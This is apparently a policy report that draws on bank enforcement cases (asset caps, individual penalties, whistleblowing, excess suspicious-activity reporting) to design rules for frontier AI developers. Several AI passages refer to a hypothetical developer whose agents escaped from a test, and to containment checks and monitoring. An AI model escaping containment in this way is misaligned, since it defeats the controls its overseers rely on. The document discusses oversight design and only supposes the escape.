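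The bank had to fund A$1 billion more of its business from shareholders, who expect a higher return than lenders, but it did not pay this money to anyone. If shareholders want 10% and lenders 3% (both invented figures), the extra requirement costs A$70 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly A$9 billion the bank was earning. This cost stays about the same each year, unlike the cost of a growth cap.

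APRA approved the bank's repair plan in June 2018, less than two months after the inquiry reported, whereas Wells Fargo needed three years to produce an acceptable plan. The inquiry probably explains much of the difference, because it had published a diagnosis and 35 recommendations before anyone began writing the plan. An independent reviewer then reported on progress every quarter, and the Australian bank published the reports.

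APRA removed the charge in two steps. In November 2020, after a favourable report and its own checks, APRA (2020) halved the charge, which raised the bank's main capital ratio by 0.17 percentage points, according to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA progress against RAP* (2020). The bank finished its plan in September 2021, but APRA (2022) waited another year to remove the remaining A$500 million, until it had tested whether the changes had taken hold. APRA used the same method at another bank, Westpac, imposing a A$1 billion charge in 2019 and later halving it.

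The cost was small, so money alone is unlikely to have driven the repair. Commonwealth Bank also had a new chief executive, a A$700 million penalty in the AUSTRAC case and a reviewer whose criticisms were public. But the staged charge gave the bank something to gain halfway through, which Wells Fargo never had.

In 2021 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, limited N26's customer growth instead of its assets. N26, a fast-growing online bank with weak controls against money laundering, could add no more than 50,000 customers a month. The limit suited the problem well because a bank must identify and monitor every new customer. A cap on assets would have done little, because a launderer can move millions through an account that is nearly empty each night. Under the customer limit, N26 could still have favored its most profitable applicants, who are not necessarily the safest.

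BaFin lifted the limit in June 2024. The month before, it had fined N26 €9.2 million for its late filing of suspicious activity reports in 2022, while the limit was in force. In December 2025 it imposed new restrictions over other weaknesses, mainly in risk management and lending. N26 had evidently improved enough to be allowed to grow again, but it was still not well run in every respect.

### Did the caps cause the repairs?

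Karen Petrou, a banking consultant, sees Wells Fargo's seven years under an asset cap as a failure by its supervisors. Campbell reports in *Wells shed its asset cap* that she thinks they should have increased the penalty if the bank was failing to comply, or lifted the cap if it had met the tests years earlier. She adds that regulators have a reason to keep restrictions too long, since they will get the blame if a released bank misbehaves. Her criticism is fair. The timetable for cutting TD's assets answers her point about increasing the penalty, but TD's order sets no deadline for the OCC.

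Others object to the secrecy. Wells Fargo's investors and critics could not see what the bank still had to do. David Zaring, a law professor, told American Banker that the handling was "problematically untransparent", and that a regulator could use the same grounds against any bank at any time because good risk management is partly a matter of opinion. Federal Reserve staff met the bank's managers every week and told them what the plans lacked, so secrecy explains little of the delay. But it does prevent outsiders from checking whether the decision to lift the cap was right. The publication of Commonwealth Bank's reviews suggests that most of the secrecy was unnecessary.

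New management is the most serious rival explanation. House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020) concludes that Wells Fargo was no closer to complying when Sloan left than when he took over in 2016. By then the cap had been in force for almost 14 months, so it wasn't sufficient. Progress came under Scharf, who said he spent more than half his time on the repairs. But the cap may be part of the reason the bank hired Scharf, an outsider, and kept paying for the work, which cost $2 billion a year by 2025. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had led its supervision of banks, credited management, the board and strict supervision. That seems about right, though he was partly judging his own work.

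The timing of the release raises another doubt, because seven enforcement actions against Wells Fargo ended in the first five months of 2025, just as a new administration took office. Politics may have sped up the release, but the Federal Reserve's governors voted unanimously to lift the cap, including Barr, whom the previous president had appointed. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee opposed the decision, citing recent cases against the bank, and wanted the Federal Reserve to break it up.

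The threat of a growth cap also seems to have deterred other banks less than people in the industry expected. One analyst said in 2023 that nearly every bank would "go to the ends of the earth" to avoid a cap, but TD was leaving most of its transactions unmonitored at the time.

### What a regulator could limit at an AI developer

Total assets say little about the risks an AI developer creates, so a regulator would have to limit something else.

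| Limit | How to measure it | How a developer could evade it | Safety work it might block | What rivals gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Count new models and major upgrades offered to outsiders | Ship an upgrade under an old name, or as a "preview" for chosen partners | Retrained models that fix a fault | Customers who want the newest model |
| New customers | Count accounts, or usage sold | Sell through a cloud company, or sell more to existing customers | Very little | The customers it turns away |
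| Training compute | Check chips, hours of use and electricity bills | Train through a partner abroad, or label training as something else | Safety training and large experiments | A lead in the next generation of models |
| Internal use of new models | Check access permissions, agent logs and computing time | Label research as testing, or have staff pass on the model's work by hand | Attacks on the company's own safeguards, and monitoring that needs the new model | Faster research, which outsiders can barely see |

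A limit on releases is the easiest to enforce because customers and competitors would notice a breach. It suits a developer that cut its testing short. But the developer can still use the unreleased model internally and, with nothing to launch, might put more of its computing power into internal research.

A limit on customers makes most sense where the danger comes from who the customers are, as at N26. Suppose a developer gives vetted laboratories access to advanced biology features, and an examiner finds that staff approve applications without reading them. The regulator could cap approvals at the number staff can check properly, say 200 a month, until a sample of files passes inspection. This cap would not reduce the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

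Training compute is measurable in principle. A developer running 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of that speed would reach the 10²⁶ operations in the state laws after about 29 days. An inspector could check the developer's reported compute against electricity bills and the chips' own logs. Deciding what counts as training is harder, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. If a limit covered only training, a developer could keep improving models like o1-mini.

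A limit on internal use would slow the AI-driven research that METR measured at Anthropic, but a regulator without examiners would rely heavily on the developer to report whether it complied. The limit could cover the number of agents, the computing time they use, or what they may access. Limiting access is probably best, because one agent that can change the company's security settings may be more dangerous than a thousand that can only read papers.

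### Exempting safety work

All of these limits except the one on customers could get in the way of repairs. Wells Fargo's cap offers a useful precedent for allowing exceptions. Dodd Frank Update's *Fed allows Wells to expand lending past cap limits* (2020) reported that in April 2020 the Federal Reserve amended the order so that the bank could make emergency pandemic loans to small businesses outside the cap. The Federal Reserve also required the bank to give up its profits from those loans, so the bank had no reason to pass off ordinary lending as pandemic relief.

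The same idea could work for AI. A developer under a compute limit could train as much as it needed for safety research, as long as it logged the runs and never sold the resulting models or used them to build new ones. A developer under a release limit could replace a faulty model after outside testers confirmed that the new version fixed the fault and was no more capable in dangerous areas. Some research would still be hard to classify. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more profitable. The regulator would need its own technical staff to judge such cases.

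### Which limits current law allows

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, which lets it limit releases and perhaps customers. The Act does not expressly let the Commission cap training compute, and it seems not to cover models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes.

No American statute lets a regulator impose any of these limits on a developer for having weak controls. The computing limits proposed in New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would cover most of the last two rows of the table. Until that bill or a similar one passes, the limits would realistically have to come from a court order or a settlement. Wells Fargo and TD consented to their caps, and OpenAI could likewise agree to a limit to end California's lawsuit.

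### A limit for a company that grows every month

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, an average increase of 23% a month. Wells Fargo's slowest-growing rival grew 18.5% in the more than seven years that Wells Fargo was under its cap. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as much as that rival, an AI developer under a cap could give up more growth in one month, relative to its size, than Wells Fargo did in the whole period. While bank caps have little effect at first, a growth cap on an AI developer would hurt it immediately.

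A growth limit on an AI developer would be powerful but hard to use. A regulator might hesitate to impose one that could ruin the company, and customers could move to a competitor with worse controls. The developer would also feel more pressure than Wells Fargo did to hurry its repairs. The order should therefore be narrow, offer partial relief early, and tie relief to tests that a rushed repair would fail.

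For the developer in the hypothetical repair order, whose agents escaped from a test, the limit could apply to the computing time that agents use for internal research. The figures here are only illustrative:

1. On the first day, the regulator freezes the agents' monthly computing time at its current level.
2. When outside engineers have validated the containment, usage may grow by 10% a month.
3. When reviewers have caught at least 95 of every 100 planted cases for two months running, it may grow by 20% a month.
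4. When the same controls have held on the developer's next two generations of models, the limit ends.
5. If the developer misses a deadline, its allowance falls by 7% a month until it catches up. After six months it would have lost about 35%.
6. The regulator must accept or reject each claim of success within 30 days, and publish its reasons with sensitive details removed.

The 7% comes from TD's order, but the cut applies monthly because a yearly one would be too slow for this industry. The sixth step addresses Petrou's complaint, since officials could no longer leave a company waiting without explanation. It would also be the hardest step for the regulator, which would need staff who could judge a containment test within 30 days.

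## Penalties for individuals, executive pay and whistleblowers

Growth caps and fines take money from shareholders, but managers and staff let the dirty money through. The manager in the earlier example who cut $60 million from the compliance budget could retire on the bonus before the bank paid any fine. Penalties for individuals are supposed to prevent that, so it matters who gets punished. At a bank with compliance failures, branch staff may have taken bribes, a compliance chief may have ignored warnings, and senior executives may have refused to pay for enough investigators. Prosecutors have had the most success against branch staff, who have the least say over how a bank is run.

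### Branch staff who took bribes

Several former TD employees have gone to prison since the bank's guilty plea. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant branch manager in New York, processed about 1,680 bank cheques worth more than $92 million for a laundering network, according to the IRS's *Two TD bank insiders sentenced to prison for facilitating money laundering, fraud* (2026). The network paid for nearly all of them with cash deposits large enough to require reports from the bank, and Aquino left the network leader's name off those reports. A colleague had warned Aquino that the activity "looks like money laundering". For this, Aquino received a little over $11,000 in gift cards. In July 2026 a judge sentenced Aquino to 46 months in prison.

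Leonardo Ayala, a retail banker at TD, was sentenced in June to two years in prison for helping to move about $5.5 million to Colombia in return for just over $6,000 in bribes. He opened fraudulent accounts, issued more than 150 debit cards to shell companies, and unblocked cards that TD's controls had restricted as suspicious, according to the Justice Department's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes, Laundering Millions* (2026).

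A third former employee, Edward Low, was sentenced to 24 months in July for fraud and false bank records, not laundering. Two more pleaded guilty during the year to helping launderers send money to Colombia. One case involved more than $26 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme*, 2026) and the other $4.8 million (Law360, *Ex-TD Bank Worker Admits Role In $4.8M Laundering Scheme*, 2026).

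These sentences may well deter other branch staff from accepting a gift card as a bribe. But Aquino and Ayala did not decide to leave 92% of TD's transaction volume unmonitored. As far as is publicly known, no TD executive has faced criminal charges.

### Compliance chiefs who ignored warnings

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer at MoneyGram, a money transfer company whose outlets fraudsters used to collect money from their victims. In April 2007, MoneyGram's fraud department gave Haider and other managers a list of 49 Canadian outlets that accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on transfers to Canada. Haider had the authority to close them but left most of them open after the sales department objected. He also organized the work so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not see the fraud department's figures. *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces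 Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2017) lists these admissions. Haider settled nine years after the conduct ended, paying $250,000 and accepting a three-year ban from compliance work at money transfer companies. FinCEN had originally set the penalty at $1 million, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office* (2017).

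The other leading case concerns Michael LaFontaine, the chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank. For at least five years, the bank limited how many alerts its monitoring software could produce, based on how many staff it had available to review them. If the limit were 500 alerts a month and the furniture shop's deposits ranked 501st, no analyst would see them, and the bank's statistics would show no backlog. Two subordinates told LaFontaine that the system was inadequate, staff wrote that the team was "stretched dangerously thin", and the OCC repeatedly warned the bank, according to FinCEN's *FinCEN Penalizes U.S. Bank Official for Corporate Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2020).

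LaFontaine paid $450,000. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020) describes this as FinCEN's first penalty on a bank compliance officer for programme failures and puts the bank's own penalties at $613 million.

FinCEN fined the casino Sparks Nugget $1 million in 2016 but took no action against its AML officer, who had documented her concerns and complained in writing about a lack of resources. Orrick's *Former Bank Executive Assessed $450,000 Penalty for Failure to Prevent Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) contrasts her case with Haider's. An officer who asks for more staff and is refused seems fairly safe from penalties if the request is on record.

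### Executives who put growth first

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, is a rare example of a chief executive convicted over an anti-money-laundering programme. In November 2023 he pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective one and resigned, and Binance agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but the judge imposed four months and a $50 million fine. FactCheck.org's *Addressing Trump’s Claims About the Pardon of Binance Founder* (2025) puts Zhao's estimated wealth at the time at $33–43 billion, so the fine was about 0.12–0.15% of it.

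President Trump pardoned Zhao about a year after his sentence ended, on 21 October 2025 according to the Justice Department's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*. The White House said the previous administration had over-prosecuted defendants like him. Seven senators said the pardon would encourage crime, and critics pointed out that Binance had helped a cryptocurrency business run by the president's sons. Whatever the motive, Zhao's case is now a weaker deterrent, particularly for executives who think they could get a pardon too.

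Most executives at banks with compliance failures lose some pay at worst. TD cut its chief executive's pay for 2024 by 89%, to about C$1.5 million, and took roughly C$30 million in total from 41 executives, about 1% of what the bank paid in penalties. Under its 2012 settlement, HSBC had to defer part of its top executives' bonuses for five years, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

Banks also have limited time to take back pay. British rules let them reclaim a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it, or ten for a senior manager under investigation. If a manager cuts the compliance budget and is awarded a bonus in 2027, and the fine comes in 2035, the bank can recover the bonus only if an investigation began within the first seven years.

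### Do banks improve after regulators punish individuals?

The two studies most relevant to penalties for individuals are discouraging. In one, by Caiazza and colleagues, Italian banks took at least two years to become more stable after the fines. A whole board paid only €114,210 on average, or about €11,000 per member for a board of ten. Because all the fines were imposed on individuals, the study can't show whether fining the banks would have worked better.

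*Enforcement actions and bank behavior* (Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, 2013) found that American enforcement actions against directors, managers and others closely connected with a bank did not seem to affect how the bank behaved. But the study followed each bank for only four quarters after an action, so it would have missed any improvement if American banks needed two years, as the Italian ones did.

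A study of New England banks is more encouraging, and suggests that personal liability makes bankers more careful, at least when they could lose much of what they own. In the 19th century, states began to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after the change had less to lose if his bank failed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. A manager's wedding date probably had little other connection to how the bank was run, so this is better evidence than a comparison of punished banks with unpunished ones.

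Modern penalties come nowhere near that. Suppose, using invented figures, that an executive can earn an extra $500,000 bonus by underfunding compliance, with a 5% chance of a personal penalty. A $450,000 fine would cost the executive $22,500 on average. Adding a three-year ban for someone who earns $1 million a year would raise the average cost to $172,500, still well below the bonus. At a 15% chance, the average cost would be $517,500, mostly because of the ban, which is more than the bonus.

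All three studies measure financial risk and not laundering, so they share the main limitation of the research on examiners.

### Britain names the responsible manager in advance

After a scandal at a large bank, it is often impossible to say who was responsible, because committees approved the decisions. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, is meant to settle this beforehand. Each senior manager signs a statement of their responsibilities, and the bank must make one of them responsible for its defences against financial crime. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize that manager, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

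The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in 2020. Almost all the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. Managers seem to have become clearer about who is in charge of what. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and there was no comparison group, so the survey is weak evidence that banks became safer or handled less criminal money.

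Penalties under the UK's Senior Managers Regime have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticized a colleague, but he kept his job. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts five years earlier. The regime may still change behaviour without many fines, since managers who are formally named as responsible for an area have a reason to ask questions about it. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed making the regime less burdensome.

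### Does liability drive good people out?

Compliance officers object that personal penalties fall on the people trying to help. A head of compliance rarely sets the budget and can't veto every customer, and a failure looks obvious in hindsight. A capable lawyer could earn as much in a job without that risk, so the banks with the worst problems would find it hardest to hire good compliance staff, even though they need them most.

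This worry is reasonable, though most of the evidence for it comes from surveys in which compliance officers say they are anxious. The American cases don't support the worst fears. Haider and LaFontaine both had specific warnings and the power to act on them, while the Sparks Nugget officer did what she could and paid no penalty.

The objection also mainly concerns whom to punish. A regulator could protect any compliance officer who reports a shortage to the board in writing, and hold the executive who refused a request to fix it responsible from then on. That would make the job safer for conscientious people, but it would also give officers a reason to write a memo and stop there. The protection should therefore require the officer to go to the regulator if the board does nothing.

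### What happened to Howard Wilkinson's warning

Howard Wilkinson ran the Baltic trading business of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest. Danske's small Estonian branch had thousands of customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries who did no obvious business in Estonia.

- **December 2013:** Wilkinson emailed managers in Copenhagen that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. He had found that one customer, a British partnership, had filed false accounts.
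- **Early 2014:** He sent further reports. The bank's own auditors visited the branch and confirmed serious problems. He left in April.
- **January 2016:** The branch finished closing its business with these foreign customers, two years after the first email.
- **September 2018:** A law firm hired by the bank reported that about €200 billion had passed through the accounts since 2007, much of it suspicious. The chief executive, Thomas Borgen, resigned.
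- **December 2022:** Danske pleaded guilty to bank fraud in the United States and agreed to pay about $2 billion to American and Danish authorities.

Wilkinson had good evidence, and the bank's auditors backed him within weeks, but nobody who read his reports had both the power and a reason to act. The law firm found that the bank had not investigated the reports properly or shown them to its board. Managers did not pass them on to the authorities, and an agreement Wilkinson signed on leaving restricted what he could say. Danish prosecutors charged Borgen but dropped the case in 2021.

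The email probably sped up the closure, but Danske had other reasons to act by then, including pressure from Estonian inspectors. It had ignored warnings since 2007, when Russia's central bank told Danish supervisors that the branch's customers might be laundering money.

### American rewards for reporting a bank

Since January 2021 a US scheme has offered rewards for reporting money laundering violations. The first version had no minimum award and no reliable funding. Congress amended it in December 2022. Under the amendment, a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties above $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of what the government collects, paid from a fund of up to $300 million. Compliance staff can qualify, which is important because they see most of the evidence.

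FinCEN's whistleblower program had received more than 270 tips by early 2024, but the agency announced no awards in the program's first four years. The tips may still have been useful, since investigations take a long time and FinCEN keeps whistleblowers' identities secret. But employees deciding whether to risk their careers can't yet point to anyone the program has rewarded.

Rewards do seem to encourage whistleblowing elsewhere. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how large American corporate frauds came to light. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large.

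The 2021 law protects employees from retaliation when they report to their own managers, even as part of their job, but it excludes employees of insured banks and credit unions. An older law covers those employees only when they report to federal authorities. An analyst who warns a manager about money laundering therefore has better federal protection at a casino than at most banks.

### An AI executive who signs the risk report

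Neither California's nor New York's AI law makes an executive personally answerable for a developer's safety reports. The company pays any fines. Anthropic created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its safety framework, but the role is voluntary and the company can change it whenever it likes.

New York already has a model for something stronger. Since 2018 its Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office, has required each bank it regulates to certify every year, through its board or a senior officer, that its transaction monitoring meets the state's rules. A certificate for an AI developer could cover facts that the signer can check:

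1. The company ran every test its framework promised, for the promised length of time.
2. The public report agrees with the confidential version, and the signer has read both.
3. The confidential version includes every written objection from staff.

In the earlier example, an executive whose company launched after two weeks of testing instead of four could not honestly sign the first line. The second line would have required someone at Anthropic to compare the two versions of the August risk report before the public one came out.

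The chief executive should sign for the launch date and the safety budget, and the head of safety should sign for the test results. If the head of safety signed for everything, the company would have a convenient person to blame. Nobody should have to certify that a model is safe, because nobody can yet measure safety well, and sensible people would refuse a job that required it.

A fine the size of LaFontaine's would mean little to an executive with shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Losing the shares or being banned from running a frontier developer would matter much more.

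### Pay that depends on safety repairs

After a serious failure, a settlement could make executives' share awards depend on fixing it. Just delaying the awards, as HSBC did with bonuses, would be a poor penalty at a fast-growing AI developer. If the developer delays $4 million of shares and the price triples in the meantime, the executive receives shares worth $12 million.

The executive should instead lose a fixed part of the held-back shares, say 10%, for every month the repair is late. On $4 million of shares, that is $400,000 a month, starting with the first missed deadline. This would make up for the main weakness of a growth cap, which is that it costs a bank little in the early months.

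Executives may rush the repair or hide bad news, as managers at Wells Fargo did when they wanted the bank's asset cap lifted. Outside testers should therefore decide when the repair is finished. No bonus should depend on having few reported incidents, because many reports may simply mean that a developer's staff are willing to speak up.

### Protection for AI workers who report a danger

The public learned in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after an outcry. Those shares were most of what some employees owned, so the company could have punished them heavily by means other than dismissal.

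The law has improved since then, but unevenly:

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Other employees and contractors |
| California's general law | All employees | Suspected breaches of law | Dangers that break no law |
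| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Suspected breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Usually requires an attempt to tell the employer before going to the authorities |
| EU whistleblower rules, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors and former workers | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers that break no rule |
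| US securities law | Employees of listed companies, and others who report to the securities regulator | Misleading statements to investors | Most safety problems |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps in American whistleblower protection. It would protect contractors as well as employees, whether they report a danger or a breach of law.

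Suppose a network engineer at a Californian developer notices that test agents can reach outside servers. The engineer does not work on safety, so SB 53's special protection does not apply. General whistleblower law applies only if the engineer reasonably believes that the open connection breaks a law, which may depend on what the company's framework promised about containment. SB 53 would cover a safety researcher who noticed the same thing, but the researcher would still have to judge whether it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Few people would want to risk their job on either judgment. A better law would protect anyone working at a developer, including contractors, who honestly and reasonably reports a serious safety problem.

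SB 53 addresses part of what went wrong at Danske. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. Under these rules, Wilkinson's emails would have reached the board within about three months. The directors could still ignore them, so a report left unanswered after, say, 60 days should go to the attorney general automatically.

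Copying the American reward scheme for whistleblowers would achieve little at current fine levels, because it pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, and California's maximum for a violation is $1 million. Even a 30% award on a penalty of that size would be only $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. A legislature could instead set a fixed award large enough to replace several years' pay, funded by charges on developers. Whistleblowers would be especially useful in AI because no American examiner reads developers' files. But to follow up on a tip, an official would still need the power to demand the documents behind it.

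## What enforcement produced besides safety: excess reports, closed accounts and paperwork

Fines, growth caps and bans fall almost entirely on banks that do too little about money laundering. Until recently, banks faced almost no penalty for doing too much, such as reporting innocent customers, closing their accounts or producing paperwork that no investigator needs. A bank that wants to protect itself therefore has good reason to do too much.

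### Why a high fine can make reports useless

The standard account of excess reporting comes from Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, who named the problem after the boy in the fable. The model has four steps:

1. The bank can pay to monitor a payment. It then gets a signal about whether the payment is laundering, and the signal is usually right.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs staff time. The report is too short to convey how suspicious the payment looked.
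3. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a legal payment.

In an invented example, 100 of a bank's 10,000 payments are laundering. Monitoring flags 90 of them, along with 990 of the 9,900 legal payments. If the bank reports only the flagged payments, it files 1,080 reports, and one in 12 concerns laundering. Of the 8,920 unflagged payments, only one in 892 is laundering.

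Filing a report costs the bank $100, and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering. An innocent-looking payment has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, so if the fine is $2 million, not reporting one costs the bank an average of $112 in fines (1/892 × 5% × $2 million). That is more than the cost of a report, so the bank reports every payment.

| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports | Share that concern laundering |
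|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $35,000 | Doesn't monitor | None | None |
| About $35,000 to $1.8 million | Reports what looks suspicious | 1,080 | 1 in 12 |
| Above about $1.8 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the police know no more than if the bank had filed nothing. Takáts shows that prosecutions then fall to the level they would reach without any reports. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has still paid for the monitoring and filing.

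The example holds the government's detection rate fixed at 5%, but in the model the government chooses how hard to investigate. Surprisingly, this means fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to get caught even if the fine stays the same. At a 10% detection rate, the bank in the example would start reporting everything once the fine passed about $890,000.

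Takáts proposes three remedies. The government could lower fines, promise banks with a good reporting record a period without fines, or charge a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of filing and so double the fine at which the bank reports everything, to about $3.6 million. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without adding to banks' total costs.

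These remedies suit a bank that wants to help the police. Takáts treats banks as "honest informants", which describes TD poorly, since its executives kept compliance budgets flat for years. A bank that profits from launderers already has a reason to report too little, and a fee would give it another.

The early evidence is suggestive but weak. Takáts found that reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. But prosecutors' priorities probably also changed after September 2001.

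In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, however, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after on-site inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspections may work better than fines because an inspector who reads the files can see when a bank is reporting indiscriminately.

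### Who uses 4.8 million reports a year?

American institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The ten largest filers sent about 45% of the reports in 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

The best-known figure on the usefulness of these reports comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 of its members. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. They employed over 14,000 people on this and related work, at a cost of about $2.4 billion. Among the banks that keep track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Very roughly, 1,000 alerts led to 40 reports, and law enforcement followed up on one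 or two of them.

The institute lobbies for large banks and was arguing for changes to the rules, so it had an interest in a low number. The bigger problem is that investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed six federal agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) and found that more than 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018. Agencies searched the data 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, although many searches were probably automatic.

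Criminal investigators at the IRS use the reports mainly to look up people they are already investigating. Only 11.7% of the investigations they opened in the 2025 fiscal year began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, but 88.6% had at least one filing on the main subject, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). Takáts's model describes reports used as tips, where each false one wastes an investigator's time. An irrelevant report in a searchable database does much less harm, because nobody has to read it unless they search for a name in it.

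The 4% figure therefore understates how much the reports help, but the 88.6% figure probably overstates it because it includes routine reports on cash transactions above $10,000. Institutions filed 21.5 million of these that year, and many people who handle a lot of cash will be in the database whether or not the reports helped anyone.

Better numbers would require law enforcement agencies to record which reports they used. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that they largely do not, so FinCEN can't tell banks which of their reports were useful, and banks have little basis for filing fewer.

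### Small banks lost business to large ones

Compliance costs small banks more relative to their size. GAO examined 11 banks and found that direct Bank Secrecy Act costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026), in *The Weight of Compliance*, studied what happened when US enforcement became much stricter at the end of 2012, around the time of HSBC's settlement. They compared the roughly 17% of counties that the White House drug-control office had designated as high-intensity drug trafficking areas with all other counties from 2010 to 2016. The same national rules applied everywhere, but banks in trafficking counties had more high-risk customers to check.

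In trafficking counties, small banks' branch numbers fell by almost 3% relative to small banks elsewhere, while the largest 1% of banks expanded. The total number of branches did not change noticeably relative to other counties. The large banks made 14% more loans to small firms under a federal community lending law, and 14–20% more home loans. Total lending in the counties showed no clear change, apart from a rise in home improvement loans.

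Local economies did slightly better. The number of business establishments rose by about 1%. Asking prices for homes rose by about 5%, and by more in poorer neighbourhoods. Total employment and wages did not change significantly. Ağca and colleagues suggest that the large banks may have been better lenders than the small ones they replaced.

The evidence for the shift to large banks is stronger than the evidence for the economic gains. The typical trafficking county had higher incomes and about six times the population of the typical county without trafficking, so it might have recovered faster from the 2008 financial crisis anyway. The shift to large banks still appeared when Ağca and colleagues compared trafficking counties only with their neighbours, or only with similar counties. Higher house prices could also mean that criminals had moved money from banks into property, though the larger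 gains in poorer areas make that less likely.

Two other results bear on whether stricter enforcement worked. Ordinary crime, such as robbery and assault, did not change noticeably. Suspicious activity reports became more concentrated in trafficking counties, whose share of reports rose from 74% in 2012 to about 80% in the next two years. That increase, like most increases in reports, is hard to interpret. Ağca and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that large banks took on more criminals because they believed they were too big to prosecute.

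### Closing the accounts of whole groups

A bank can also avoid trouble by dropping customers. Suppose a shop that sends migrants' wages abroad pays its bank $4,000 a year in fees and costs the bank $6,000 a year to monitor properly. The bank loses $2,000 a year on an honest shop and risks a large fine over a dishonest one. Working out which shops are honest would cost even more, so the bank closes all the shops' accounts.

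Greg Baer told the Senate on the banking industry's behalf that banks were leaving regions and businesses that regulators classed as high risk (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Ağca and colleagues cite GAO reports in which many banks gave fines and stricter enforcement as reasons for cutting back near the Mexican border. When banks withdraw, honest customers lose a service they need, and criminals may switch to cash or a less careful bank, where the police learn less about them.

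Since 2025 the US government has also put pressure on banks that turn customers away. An executive order that August told regulators to find banks that had restricted customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. According to Gibson Dunn, the order called for remedies including fines, and for referring some cases to the attorney general. In December the OCC (2025) released preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks.

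Its fuller report, published in October 2026, found that all nine banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to refuse or limit services on such grounds, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). Some policies restricted whole industries, including coal, oil and firearms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, then began acting against the nine banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

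Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated. That goes further than the finding, which concerns what the policies may have led to, not how many customers lost accounts over their views. The OCC also bears some responsibility. Mondaq's *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation* points out that many of the practices seem to match the agency's own earlier criteria on "reputation risk". Gould has partly accepted this. He told American Banker, in *Gould focuses on OCC role in debanking fracas*, that the agency was examining whether its own actions had contributed.

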